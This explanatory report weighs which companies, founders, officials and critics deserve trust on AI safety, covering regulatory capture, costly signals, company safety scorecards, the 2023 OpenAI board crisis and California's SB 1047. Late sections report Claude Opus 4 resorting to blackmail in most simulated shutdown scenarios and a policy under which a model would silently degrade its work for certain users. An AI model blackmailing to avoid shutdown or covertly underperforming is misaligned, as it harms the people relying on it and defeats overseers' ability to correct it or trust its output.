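# Who should be trusted on AI safety: the dispute between AI companies, their founders, governments and critics

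## Who asks to be trusted on AI safety, and on what grounds

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. People use the phrase for very different harms, including biased or faulty decisions, compulsive chatbot use, cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and, at the extreme, machines that humans can no longer control. Most of the political argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. Outsiders can use these models, but they cannot easily check how a company trained one, what its pre-release tests showed, or how it responded to bad results. Legislators, journalists and the public therefore have to rely on other people's accounts for much of this information.

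Many people and organizations claim to speak for reducing the risks of AI. This report calls them all safety advocates, though the dispute is about which of them deserve the name. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) likened "AI safety" to "election integrity", a phrase that everyone endorses but each speaker defines differently. By September 2026, when four leading American companies endorsed a possible pause in development, most people agreed that the industry needed oversight. Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few trusted the industry to shape that oversight, and few trusted the safety advocates who came from inside the industry.

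### The claimants

The frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division as the best-known American ones, ask for trust because they build the models and know them best. Each points to its safety record, which includes the tests it ran, the safeguards it added, the incidents it had and the promises it kept or broke. Several also publish a safety framework, a policy stating which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. Anthropic also cites its founding by people who left OpenAI out of concern for safety. Olson accepts that this concern is honest, but also points to the share sale Anthropic was then preparing, in which many expected it to seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. The same people can be both afraid of AI and ambitious, so a listener has trouble telling which motive is behind a given statement.

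Three founders ask to be trusted partly as individuals, on the ground that they saw the danger early and acted on it, sometimes to their own disadvantage. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI, left it and later started a competitor. He has predicted both the "destruction" of civilisation and an "age of abundance", as Fortune (2023) noted. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he opposed regulatory capture (roughly, the bending of rules to suit the firms they govern) while recommending licences for AI systems above a certain capability, according to Fortune (2023). Dario Amodei left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. The three are well informed about one another, but they also compete, so each has an interest in criticising the other two.

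Government officials ask for trust on the grounds that voters chose them, or chose the president who appointed them. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has used that position to accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company against that charge, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. But officials often lack knowledge of AI. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, judged that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies, while the government is trying to catch up. It added that the companies lack expertise in national security.

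Employees ask to be trusted because they have seen things that no outsider has, and because speaking up may end their careers. When the head of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, the group charged with limiting harm from advanced AI, left noisily in 2024, Axios reported that the departure had revived Silicon Valley's debate over AI safety. But an employee sees only part of a large company, may hold shares in it, and may have quarrelled with its managers over matters other than safety.

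Non-profits and third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test a company's models or check its safety practices, ask for trust because they do not sell AI. Campaigners among them have worked largely through public statements. NonZero Newsletter lists a 2023 call for a six-month pause in training powerful models, a one-sentence warning the same year that ranked extinction from AI with nuclear war, and a later statement against building "superintelligence" without confidence in its safety, whose signatories ranged from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to the former Trump official Steve Bannon. Opponents question these groups' independence. Olson writes that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the models free of charge for their analyses and take money from funders concerned with existential risk, and sceptics treat the ties between Anthropic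 and METR, a prominent evaluator, as disqualifying. Writers who describe the dispute can have similar ties. Justen opens *A guide to the AI tribes* by disclosing that a major funder of AI safety work also funds his employer.

Another group of critics thinks that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms already under way. *Brainrot* (2026) makes that case about addiction and the loss of skills, and counts the AI industry among the groups trying to influence regulators' priorities. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, want policy to confront business interests instead of accommodating them. These critics ask to be trusted because they focus on harm that people can document today and are independent of the companies. Investors and free-market think tanks also dismiss talk of catastrophe, but they want fewer rules.

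### Four questions in one

Arguments about all these people mix four questions: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the claim is true, whether the speaker is competent to judge the danger or to manage it, and whether the speaker has the right to decide something that affects everybody.

Gavin Baker, a technology investor, treated sincerity and the right to decide as separate questions in September 2026, after Amodei had published proposals for regulating AI. Baker thought that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would help Anthropic's business in the long run, but he still objected to them. "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence," Olson quotes him as writing. That objection would hold even if Amodei were right about the danger and better placed than anyone to handle it, so proving his good faith would not answer it. Conversely, a legislator can have every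 right to vote on an AI bill but be unable to tell a sound safety test from a poor one.

Most of the public attacks nonetheless go to sincerity, and they lean on two pieces of American economics.

### Regulatory capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly to its benefit, contrary to the assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public. The state can coerce, which no firm can do, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Firms usually prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

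Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, so that trucks threatened the railways less. Together, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. This is decent evidence that private interests shaped the rules, but a regulator who cared only about the public would also have allowed heavier trucks on stronger roads, so his example mixes private and public interests.

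Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but the phrase has been associated with it ever since. It now usually means shaping rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, rather than the public. Some writers use it more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that includes any influence of special interests on any kind of state intervention. That definition covers nearly all lobbying, including lobbying by safety groups. The narrower meaning is more useful, because an accuser must then show that the public lost something.

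*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that regulatory capture need not involve corruption. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, it ordinarily happens because lawmakers know that they do not understand the technology, so they ask people who do, and who mostly work for the dominant companies. A rule that benefits big firms can still be a good one. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's example of American drug approval, where requiring proof that medicines are safe and effective may well do good on balance, even though it costs small firms relatively more than large ones.

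People use "regulatory capture" to make two opposite accusations about AI companies. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley mean that leading companies want rules because rules or a slowdown could preserve their lead. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews with experts, who chiefly feared that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with skewed priorities. The channel of influence they named most often was agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* describes similar influence using press coverage. Its researchers found 249 cases that fitted their list of capture patterns in 100 articles published around four policy events between 2023 and 2025. That count measures how often reporters described such conduct, not how many rules changed as a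 result. Because a company can be accused of capture whether it supports a bill or fights it, the accusation means little unless the accuser names the rule, the firm that gains and the public interest that suffers.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle gave the suspicion a more memorable form in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. As a government economist in the 1970s, he had expected companies to welcome his efforts against costly rules, but some feared that he would succeed. He explained why using the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds, which gave them a public justification. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because they closed their competitors for a day. The laws were also easy for regulators to administer.

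Yandle later called this a "crude" theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. It explains how a law can find supporters and why the law is then hard to repeal. The theory does not address whether Sunday drinking does any harm.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone, and his bootleggers would profit from restrictions. R Street, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Andreessen goes further and says anyone paid a salary or grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger. By that test, almost nobody who studies a danger for a living could be believed about it, and neither could an investor in AI companies, such as Andreessen, who argues against regulating them. He concedes that questioning people's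 motives "isn't sufficient" and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. He answers that AI is mathematics and has no goals of its own, then returns to the believers' motives.

### When a motive attack is fair

A motive attack is an argument that people should discount a claim because of what its speaker stands to gain. Logic textbooks call this the circumstantial *ad hominem* and usually list it as a fallacy, because a speaker's interests are irrelevant to the merits of their position. The philosopher David Hitchcock describes this standard treatment in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*. Most specialists prefer to define a fallacy as a deceptively bad argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*.

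Textbooks that treat personal attacks as a fallacy admit exceptions. In *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* Hitchcock discusses three that Ralph Johnson and Tony Blair accept: when someone appeals to an expert's authority, when someone seeks a position of public trust, and when a statement rests on a person's say-so. He observes that the criticism in these cases is not a reply to an argument. The audience has to rely on a person, so facts about that person matter. One of his examples is a letter from a fur-trade executive attacking Brigitte Bardot's record after she called for an end to the Canadian seal hunt. The press had reported no arguments from her, only an appeal that drew attention because she was famous. The executive's question about her standing was therefore relevant, though it did not show that the hunt should continue.

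The same distinction applies to claims about AI. If a company publishes a test that any competent laboratory can repeat, its financial interest is a reason to repeat the test, but not to think the result wrong. If the company reports that an unreleased model behaved dangerously, or safely, in trials that nobody else saw, that report is testimony, and the company's motive bears directly on how much it is worth. Because companies hold so much of the evidence, a large share of what the public hears about frontier AI is testimony, and attacks on motive are fair more often than they would be in a debate over published data. Companies can change that by letting outsiders check their claims.

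Even fair attacks on a speaker's credibility have limits. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, holds that doubting an opponent's good faith is not a logical mistake as long as the doubt is presumptive and provisional, so that further evidence can remove it. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, treat the matter as one of probability. In one of their sample dialogues, a scientist vouches for her own honesty after twice being found to have tampered with results, and her word clearly carries much less weight. But discounting a statement does not provide evidence that it is false. If listeners give no weight to a biased witness's statement that a model is dangerous, they have gained no evidence either way, and so have no new reason to think the model is safe.

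Accusations of hypocrisy are similar. It is reasonable to ask Amodei, Altman and Musk why they build AI if they say it might destroy humanity, and all three owe an explanation. But any inconsistency on their part doesn't change the size of the danger. Such attacks often persuade people more than they should. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that bias can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

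### Safety-washing and costly signals

An interested party's conduct should be better evidence of its trustworthiness than its statements, provided the conduct is hard to fake. Critics use the term "safety-washing", modelled on "greenwashing", for presenting ordinary or self-serving conduct as safety work to gain trust.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, give the word a narrower, measurable meaning, which is presenting gains in a model's general ability as gains in safety. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on general tests into a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks tracked it. MT-Bench, which grades how well answers match human preferences and which researchers used as a measure of alignment, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American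 college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. A company could therefore train a bigger model, change nothing about its safety and report progress on "alignment". The finding does not show whether any company has misled people this way.

The charge of safety-washing is harder to prove outside such benchmarks. One commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that an oil company's critics can look at its emissions, whereas nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety. Without an agreed standard, "safety-washing" can end up meaning only safety work that the accuser thinks is unimportant.

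A costly signal is an act that reveals intentions because an insincere actor would be less willing to pay for it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, borrows the idea from the study of international relations, and puts the stress on the political, reputational or monetary price of backing down. It describes four kinds:

- *Tying hands*: a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that is embarrassing to break.
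- *Sunk costs*: money spent at the outset, for instance on testing facilities.
- *Instalment costs*: a price that falls due later and keeps falling due, as with continuing verification.
- *Reducible costs*: an expense paid up front that the sender can recover over time, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, the political scientist Kai Quek (2020) reported experiments in which all four mechanisms raised credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. Credibility means that an audience believes the signal, and audiences can be wrong. An action is evidence of sincerity to the extent that sincere companies are more likely to take it than insincere ones, so even a huge expense proves little if an insincere company would happily pay it as advertising.

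In an invented example, 100 of 200 AI companies are sincere about safety and the other 100 are merely self-interested. A safety law is backed by 90% of the sincere companies and by 60% of the self-interested ones, which support it because it is popular or burdens their rivals. Of the 150 supporters, 90 are sincere, so learning that a company backs the law raises the probability that it is sincere from 50% to only 60%. An act that hurts the company is stronger evidence if, for example, 60% of the sincere companies and 10% of the self-interested ones would perform it. Then 60 of the 70 companies that perform it are sincere, or about 86%. In general, the odds that a company is sincere after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the rate among sincere companies divided by the rate among self-interested ones, which is 1.5 for backing the law and 6 for the act that hurts the company.

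A company's inaction is also evidence about its sincerity. Only 10 of the 50 companies that do not back the law are sincere (20%), compared with 40 of the 130 that decline the painful act (about 31%). Failing to back the law, the easier act, is therefore stronger evidence of insincerity.

These percentages are made up, and people in real disputes disagree about them. A critic who thinks that 95% of self-interested leaders would back the law, because it keeps competitors out, should count support as very slight evidence against sincerity. The result also depends on the starting point. Someone who begins by giving the company a 10% chance of being sincere ends at 40% after the painful act, while someone who begins at even odds ends at 86%, and neither has made a mistake. The calculation treats companies as fixed types, but a real company employs thousands of people with mixed motives and may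 change under pressure from investors. Once companies learn that a sacrifice reliably earns trust, and that trust brings customers or influence, more self-interested companies will make it, and the share that would do so will rise above 10%. Several good deeds that come from one public-relations plan are closer to one piece of evidence than to several, so an observer cannot multiply their effects as if they were independent.

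### The right to decide

Even complete sincerity would not settle whether those who ask to be trusted on AI safety make true claims, are competent, or have a legitimate right to decide. Tests and incidents help show whether a claim is true, and a safety record helps show competence.

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), the standard account in the study of organisations, defines legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable or proper within some shared system of norms and beliefs. Legitimacy takes three forms: pragmatic, when the audience benefits; moral, when the audience approves on principle; and cognitive, when the organisation makes sense to people or they take it for granted. An AI company can gain much pragmatic legitimacy among customers who like its product, but this gives it no claim to the trust of people who never use the product and would bear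 the consequences of a disaster or a needless slowdown.

For them the word has to mean something stronger, the accepted right of a person or body to make decisions that bind others. Elected officials have the most obvious claim to that right, within their legal powers, and they do not immediately lose it if they lie or blunder. A company has authority over its own models because it owns them, but its right to make choices that affect everyone else is disputed. Ericson and colleagues, who call their approach explicitly anti-capitalist, want democratic control over the technology. Baker, a professional investor in it, also opposes control by a few people. Both objections would be just as strong if every founder in the industry were honest.

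## Attempts to grade the companies' safety, from 2023 to 2026

Safety records could settle some of these disputes if outsiders could measure them. An early attempt was *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on costly signals in AI by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, which CSET published in October 2023. Toner was a strategy director at CSET and sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. Most of the paper concerns governments. Two of its three case studies cover military AI and official support for "democratic AI", and the third examines what companies reveal about their intentions when they release a language model.

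### A director compares OpenAI with Anthropic

The paper used its four types of signal to compare one decision by OpenAI with one by Anthropic. In 2023, OpenAI published a "system card" with its GPT-4 model, describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers liked the document, but the paper argued that it did little to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company had launched ChatGPT four months earlier. That launch had alarmed competitors, and Google had created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a modest research preview, and its customers were already using the underlying model, which is presumably why the company published no comparable safety testing for ChatGPT.

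Anthropic delayed its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. "Decoding Intentions" classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost and credited Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused elsewhere.

This is weak evidence for ranking two companies. The delay is good evidence of Anthropic's sincerity only if a self-interested company would have released Claude sooner, and a young company with an unfinished product might have waited anyway. The paper took Anthropic's aim to be better industry norms rather than a larger market share later, but the delay was supposed to be the evidence for that motive. Google's reaction to ChatGPT shows that the launch had bad effects on the industry, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI had tested its model properly.

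Altman reprimanded Toner in an email that the New York Times obtained, saying the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach, Futurism reports. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. He had a point, since a regulator could quote a director against her own company. He also tried to get Toner off the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*.

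In November 2023 Toner and three other directors fired Altman. Staff threatened to leave en masse, and within days he was back with a largely new board. The directors' later accounts suggest that the crisis arose from a quarrel that predated the paper. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reports Toner's claim that Altman lied to other directors about her after the paper came out, when the board was already seriously discussing his dismissal.

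More evidence came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Tasha McCauley, another of the four, said Altman had misled a fellow director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, had considered removing Altman for at least a year before voting to do so, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the removal and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reports. McCauley raised the same concerns and said senior managers had complained about him, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

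*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists several complaints about safety procedure. In one, Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. In another, Microsoft ran a trial of GPT-4 in India that the committee had not cleared, and Altman did not mention it to the directors.

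These witnesses all voted to fire Altman, so they have an interest in defending that decision, although Sutskever later regretted it and signed a letter calling for Altman's return. They all say the distrust came before the paper. The paper probably started the fight over Toner's seat, and Altman's conduct in that fight gave the directors one more reason to act.

### Three scorecards

Later graders worked from outside the companies and replaced single decisions with long checklists.

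*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration. Fifteen of the companies made the promises in 2023, and Apple made them a year later. The promises included attacking their own models to find faults ("red-teaming"), paying outsiders who report vulnerabilities, marking AI-generated images and sound, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Press reports and leaks did not count.

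The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for that promise, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower figure must be right, because with 11 zeros and no score above 66.7%, the average cannot exceed 21%.

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, marked the safety frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The study, first published in December 2025 and since revised, uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. Each framework receives a mark from 0 to 100% on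 each criterion, and a commitment worded "we will" earns more than one worded "we may consider".

Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%. The paper calls its standard aspirational, so the low marks partly reflect where the bar was set. But it also calculates that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision any competitor had already adopted on each criterion, so the leaders could improve a great deal without inventing anything. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero.

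The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of these attempts. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain results.

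Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grades in that domain, a D+ each.

### How far the rankings agree

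The table gives the scores of seven American companies that appear in at least two of the three assessments. The index scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0.

| Company | White House promises (to end of 2024) | Safety frameworks | Safety index, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
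| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | not a signatory | 16% | F (0.65) |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places every time, which is decent evidence that they publish more about safety than the others. Their order is much less certain. On the White House promises, they are one indicator apart, 25 points to 24. Two team members first scored every company separately and disagreed on 117 of 480 decisions, or about seven per company. The whole team then settled the differences, but a one-point gap could easily have gone the other way. In a study of safety frameworks, the two companies' scores are one percentage point apart, and the researchers accept that reasonable evaluators might differ.

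The gap between them is wider in the index. But the Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the gap is larger than the disagreement among reviewers. The letter grades also make small differences look larger. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C in this one, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the usual cutoff for a C+.

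Whether Google or Meta ranks higher depends on what the graders read. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework describes concrete scenarios of harm and makes firmer commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Assessments that also count published research and test reports rank Google higher. AI Lab Watch, an independent tracker, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

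The three assessments are also not fully independent of one another. For its frameworks domain, the index borrowed SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, though the index's own panel did the grading. All three rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that describes its practices well but carries them out badly could score too highly on all of them.

How a reader weights the domains also matters. For a reader who cares mainly about harm that AI is already doing, the relevant grades are those for current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- and Meta got a D-. Even these grades are a rough guide, because four of the domain's nine indicators are sets of benchmark tests, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on some safety benchmarks largely track a model's general ability. The institute also acknowledges that the domain probably understates harms such as self-harm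 linked to chatbots, which are hard to count or compare between companies.

### Published policy and actual conduct

Wang and colleagues point out that companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish. A company that guards its model weights closely but doesn't disclose this gets no credit, though it may have good reason to stay silent, since a full description of its defences could help a thief. Some companies also got points without doing anything. Fourteen of the 16 received full credit for marking AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because their models produced neither. Meta received a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to credit helpful steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted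 them.

The gap between what a company writes and what it does can be even wider for frameworks. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually reports them. The draft framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and the final framework, published the following month, had no such thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report both facts, but they score only what companies commit to in their frameworks. They also acknowledge that a company could score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything dangerous.

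*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this weakness "fakeability", meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. A framework is easy to fake when a company first publishes it, but harder once somebody can check the company's conduct against it. California now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

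Companies can also rewrite their promises. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger points. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had put anything lasting in its place. Such changes can also make a score out of date. The framework study's 34% for Anthropic refers to a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

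The index comes closer to measuring conduct than the other two assessments, because its evidence includes news reports, outside benchmark results and company structure. But it cannot verify what companies disclose and has to assume that official reports are true. It also uses a questionnaire, which five companies answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai), and those five hold the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to reply, but replying is itself one of the 37 indicators and the answers supply evidence for others, so some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table may reflect only willingness to reply.

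### The graders' own interests

None of the graders sells a frontier model, but some have a stake in the result. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, then ranked it third out of 12, ahead of those of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. SaferAI's researchers disclose this connection. Favouritism could explain the high rank, but a framework written with advice from the people who designed the test would probably do well even if it were marked honestly. The study includes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 marks, so readers can check the score.

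The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning organisation as well as a grader. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, has complained that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding standards, according to The American Bazaar. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised. The institute says the reviewers were volunteers, chosen for their expertise and absence of conflicts of interest. They include respected academics, but also Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

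The institute's funding does not suggest an obvious bias. Its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, and xAI received an F even though Musk was an important early donor. The institute does have a reason to grade the whole industry harshly, because it campaigns for regulation and good marks would weaken the case for new laws. That is a reason to be cautious about how low the grades are, but it does much less to explain why Anthropic finished above OpenAI, or Meta above xAI.

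Other critics think assessments like these reward the wrong work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that since its first safety policy Anthropic has focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected harm from the AI people already use, including ordinary chatbot errors. Both the framework study and much of the index concern catastrophic risk, so a company with Anthropic's priorities has an advantage. Whether that advantage is fair depends on how serious one thinks those risks are.

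### Incidents, and the penalty for reporting them

Incidents should be better evidence than policies, because they show what happened. In 2026 the index added an indicator for major incidents and how companies responded to them. That year companies disclosed incidents involving OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and others involving Google's Gemini. The AI Now Institute notes that criminals have used Anthropic's Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to write malware, and that, according to cybersecurity researchers, someone used it to steal Mexican government data.

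Readers cannot use a list like this to tell which company is safest, because a model with hundreds of millions of users will be misused more often than an obscure one with the same safeguards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that documented incidents are increasing, and that companies became less transparent about their models in 2025 after improving the year before. The increase in incidents could reflect worse models, wider use or closer attention from journalists.

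For faults that only the developer can notice, the number the public hears about is the number that exist, multiplied by the share the company finds and the share of those it publishes. Suppose one company's model has 20 serious faults. Its testers find 80% of them and it publishes everything they find, so the public hears of 16. A competitor's model has 60 serious faults, but its testers find only 10% and it publishes half of those, so the public hears of three. Anyone who counts reports will conclude that the second company is about five times as safe, although its model has three times as many faults. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figures, so a clean record on its own is weak evidence of safety.

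Anthropic has run into this problem with its own tests. In May 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4, placed in a simulated company and told that it was about to be shut down, resorted to blackmail in 84% of test scenarios. Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral* describes the worldwide alarm the finding caused nine months later. A company that never ran such a test would have had no figure for newspapers to print. The testers had constructed the situation, so the 84% figure does not show how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

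When Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026, its system card said that the quality of the model's work would silently drop if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models, according to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*. The terms of service forbade this use. Researchers protested, and Anthropic promised to make the restriction visible, as WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports. They were right to object, because a tool that secretly does worse work can spoil research without the researcher knowing. But they could object so quickly only because Anthropic had disclosed the restriction. An observer should count the policy against the company and the disclosure in its favor, and a single overall grade hides both judgments.

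The index partly separates incidents from the reporting of them. It counts incidents in the grade for current harms, and credits companies for reporting serious ones to governments in the grade for information sharing. That is sensible, but one well-reported failure can lower the first grade and raise the second, by amounts that each reviewer decides. A fairer comparison would need outsiders to run the same tests on every company's models, with enough access to find what the company might have missed. Evaluators such as METR have begun to get some of that access.

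Decisions to hold a model back are similarly hard to score. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. According to *The Deferral Trap*, it gave selected technology companies access so that they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic gave up sales, but announcing that a model is too capable to release is also good publicity.

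Suppose instead that a company shelved a finished model because it failed a safety test. The failure would reflect badly on how the company trained the model, but shelving it would show a willingness to act on a bad result. Toner and her co-authors praised Anthropic for holding back Claude, and by the same reasoning this company would deserve some credit. It would arguably deserve more if it gave the failed test as its reason, because a company indifferent to safety could have released the model and hidden the result.

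## California's safety bills and OpenAI's subpoenas to their supporters

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two California AI safety bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. A company commits itself to little by saying it favours regulation in general. The companies' letters about these bills are more useful evidence because they address specific duties the companies would have had to carry out.

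### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered altered versions of those models if the alteration cost more than $10 million.

Developers would have had to write and follow a "safety and security protocol", much like the safety frameworks some companies already published. They would also have had to keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024) adds that developers would have had to assess whether a model could create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. After a catastrophe, a court could have considered the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer was liable. In some cases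 the state's attorney general could have asked a court to step in before any harm occurred.

### Positions on SB 1047

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote letters about the bill on 21 August 2024, a week before the State Assembly voted on it.

Anthropic (2024) had asked for changes several weeks earlier. It objected mainly to a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, whose detailed guidance the state could have enforced before any harm occurred. Legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the enforcement powers. In the August letter, Dario Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic wanted. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said he wasn't certain. He still had objections, including that the whistleblower protections were too broad and open to abuse.

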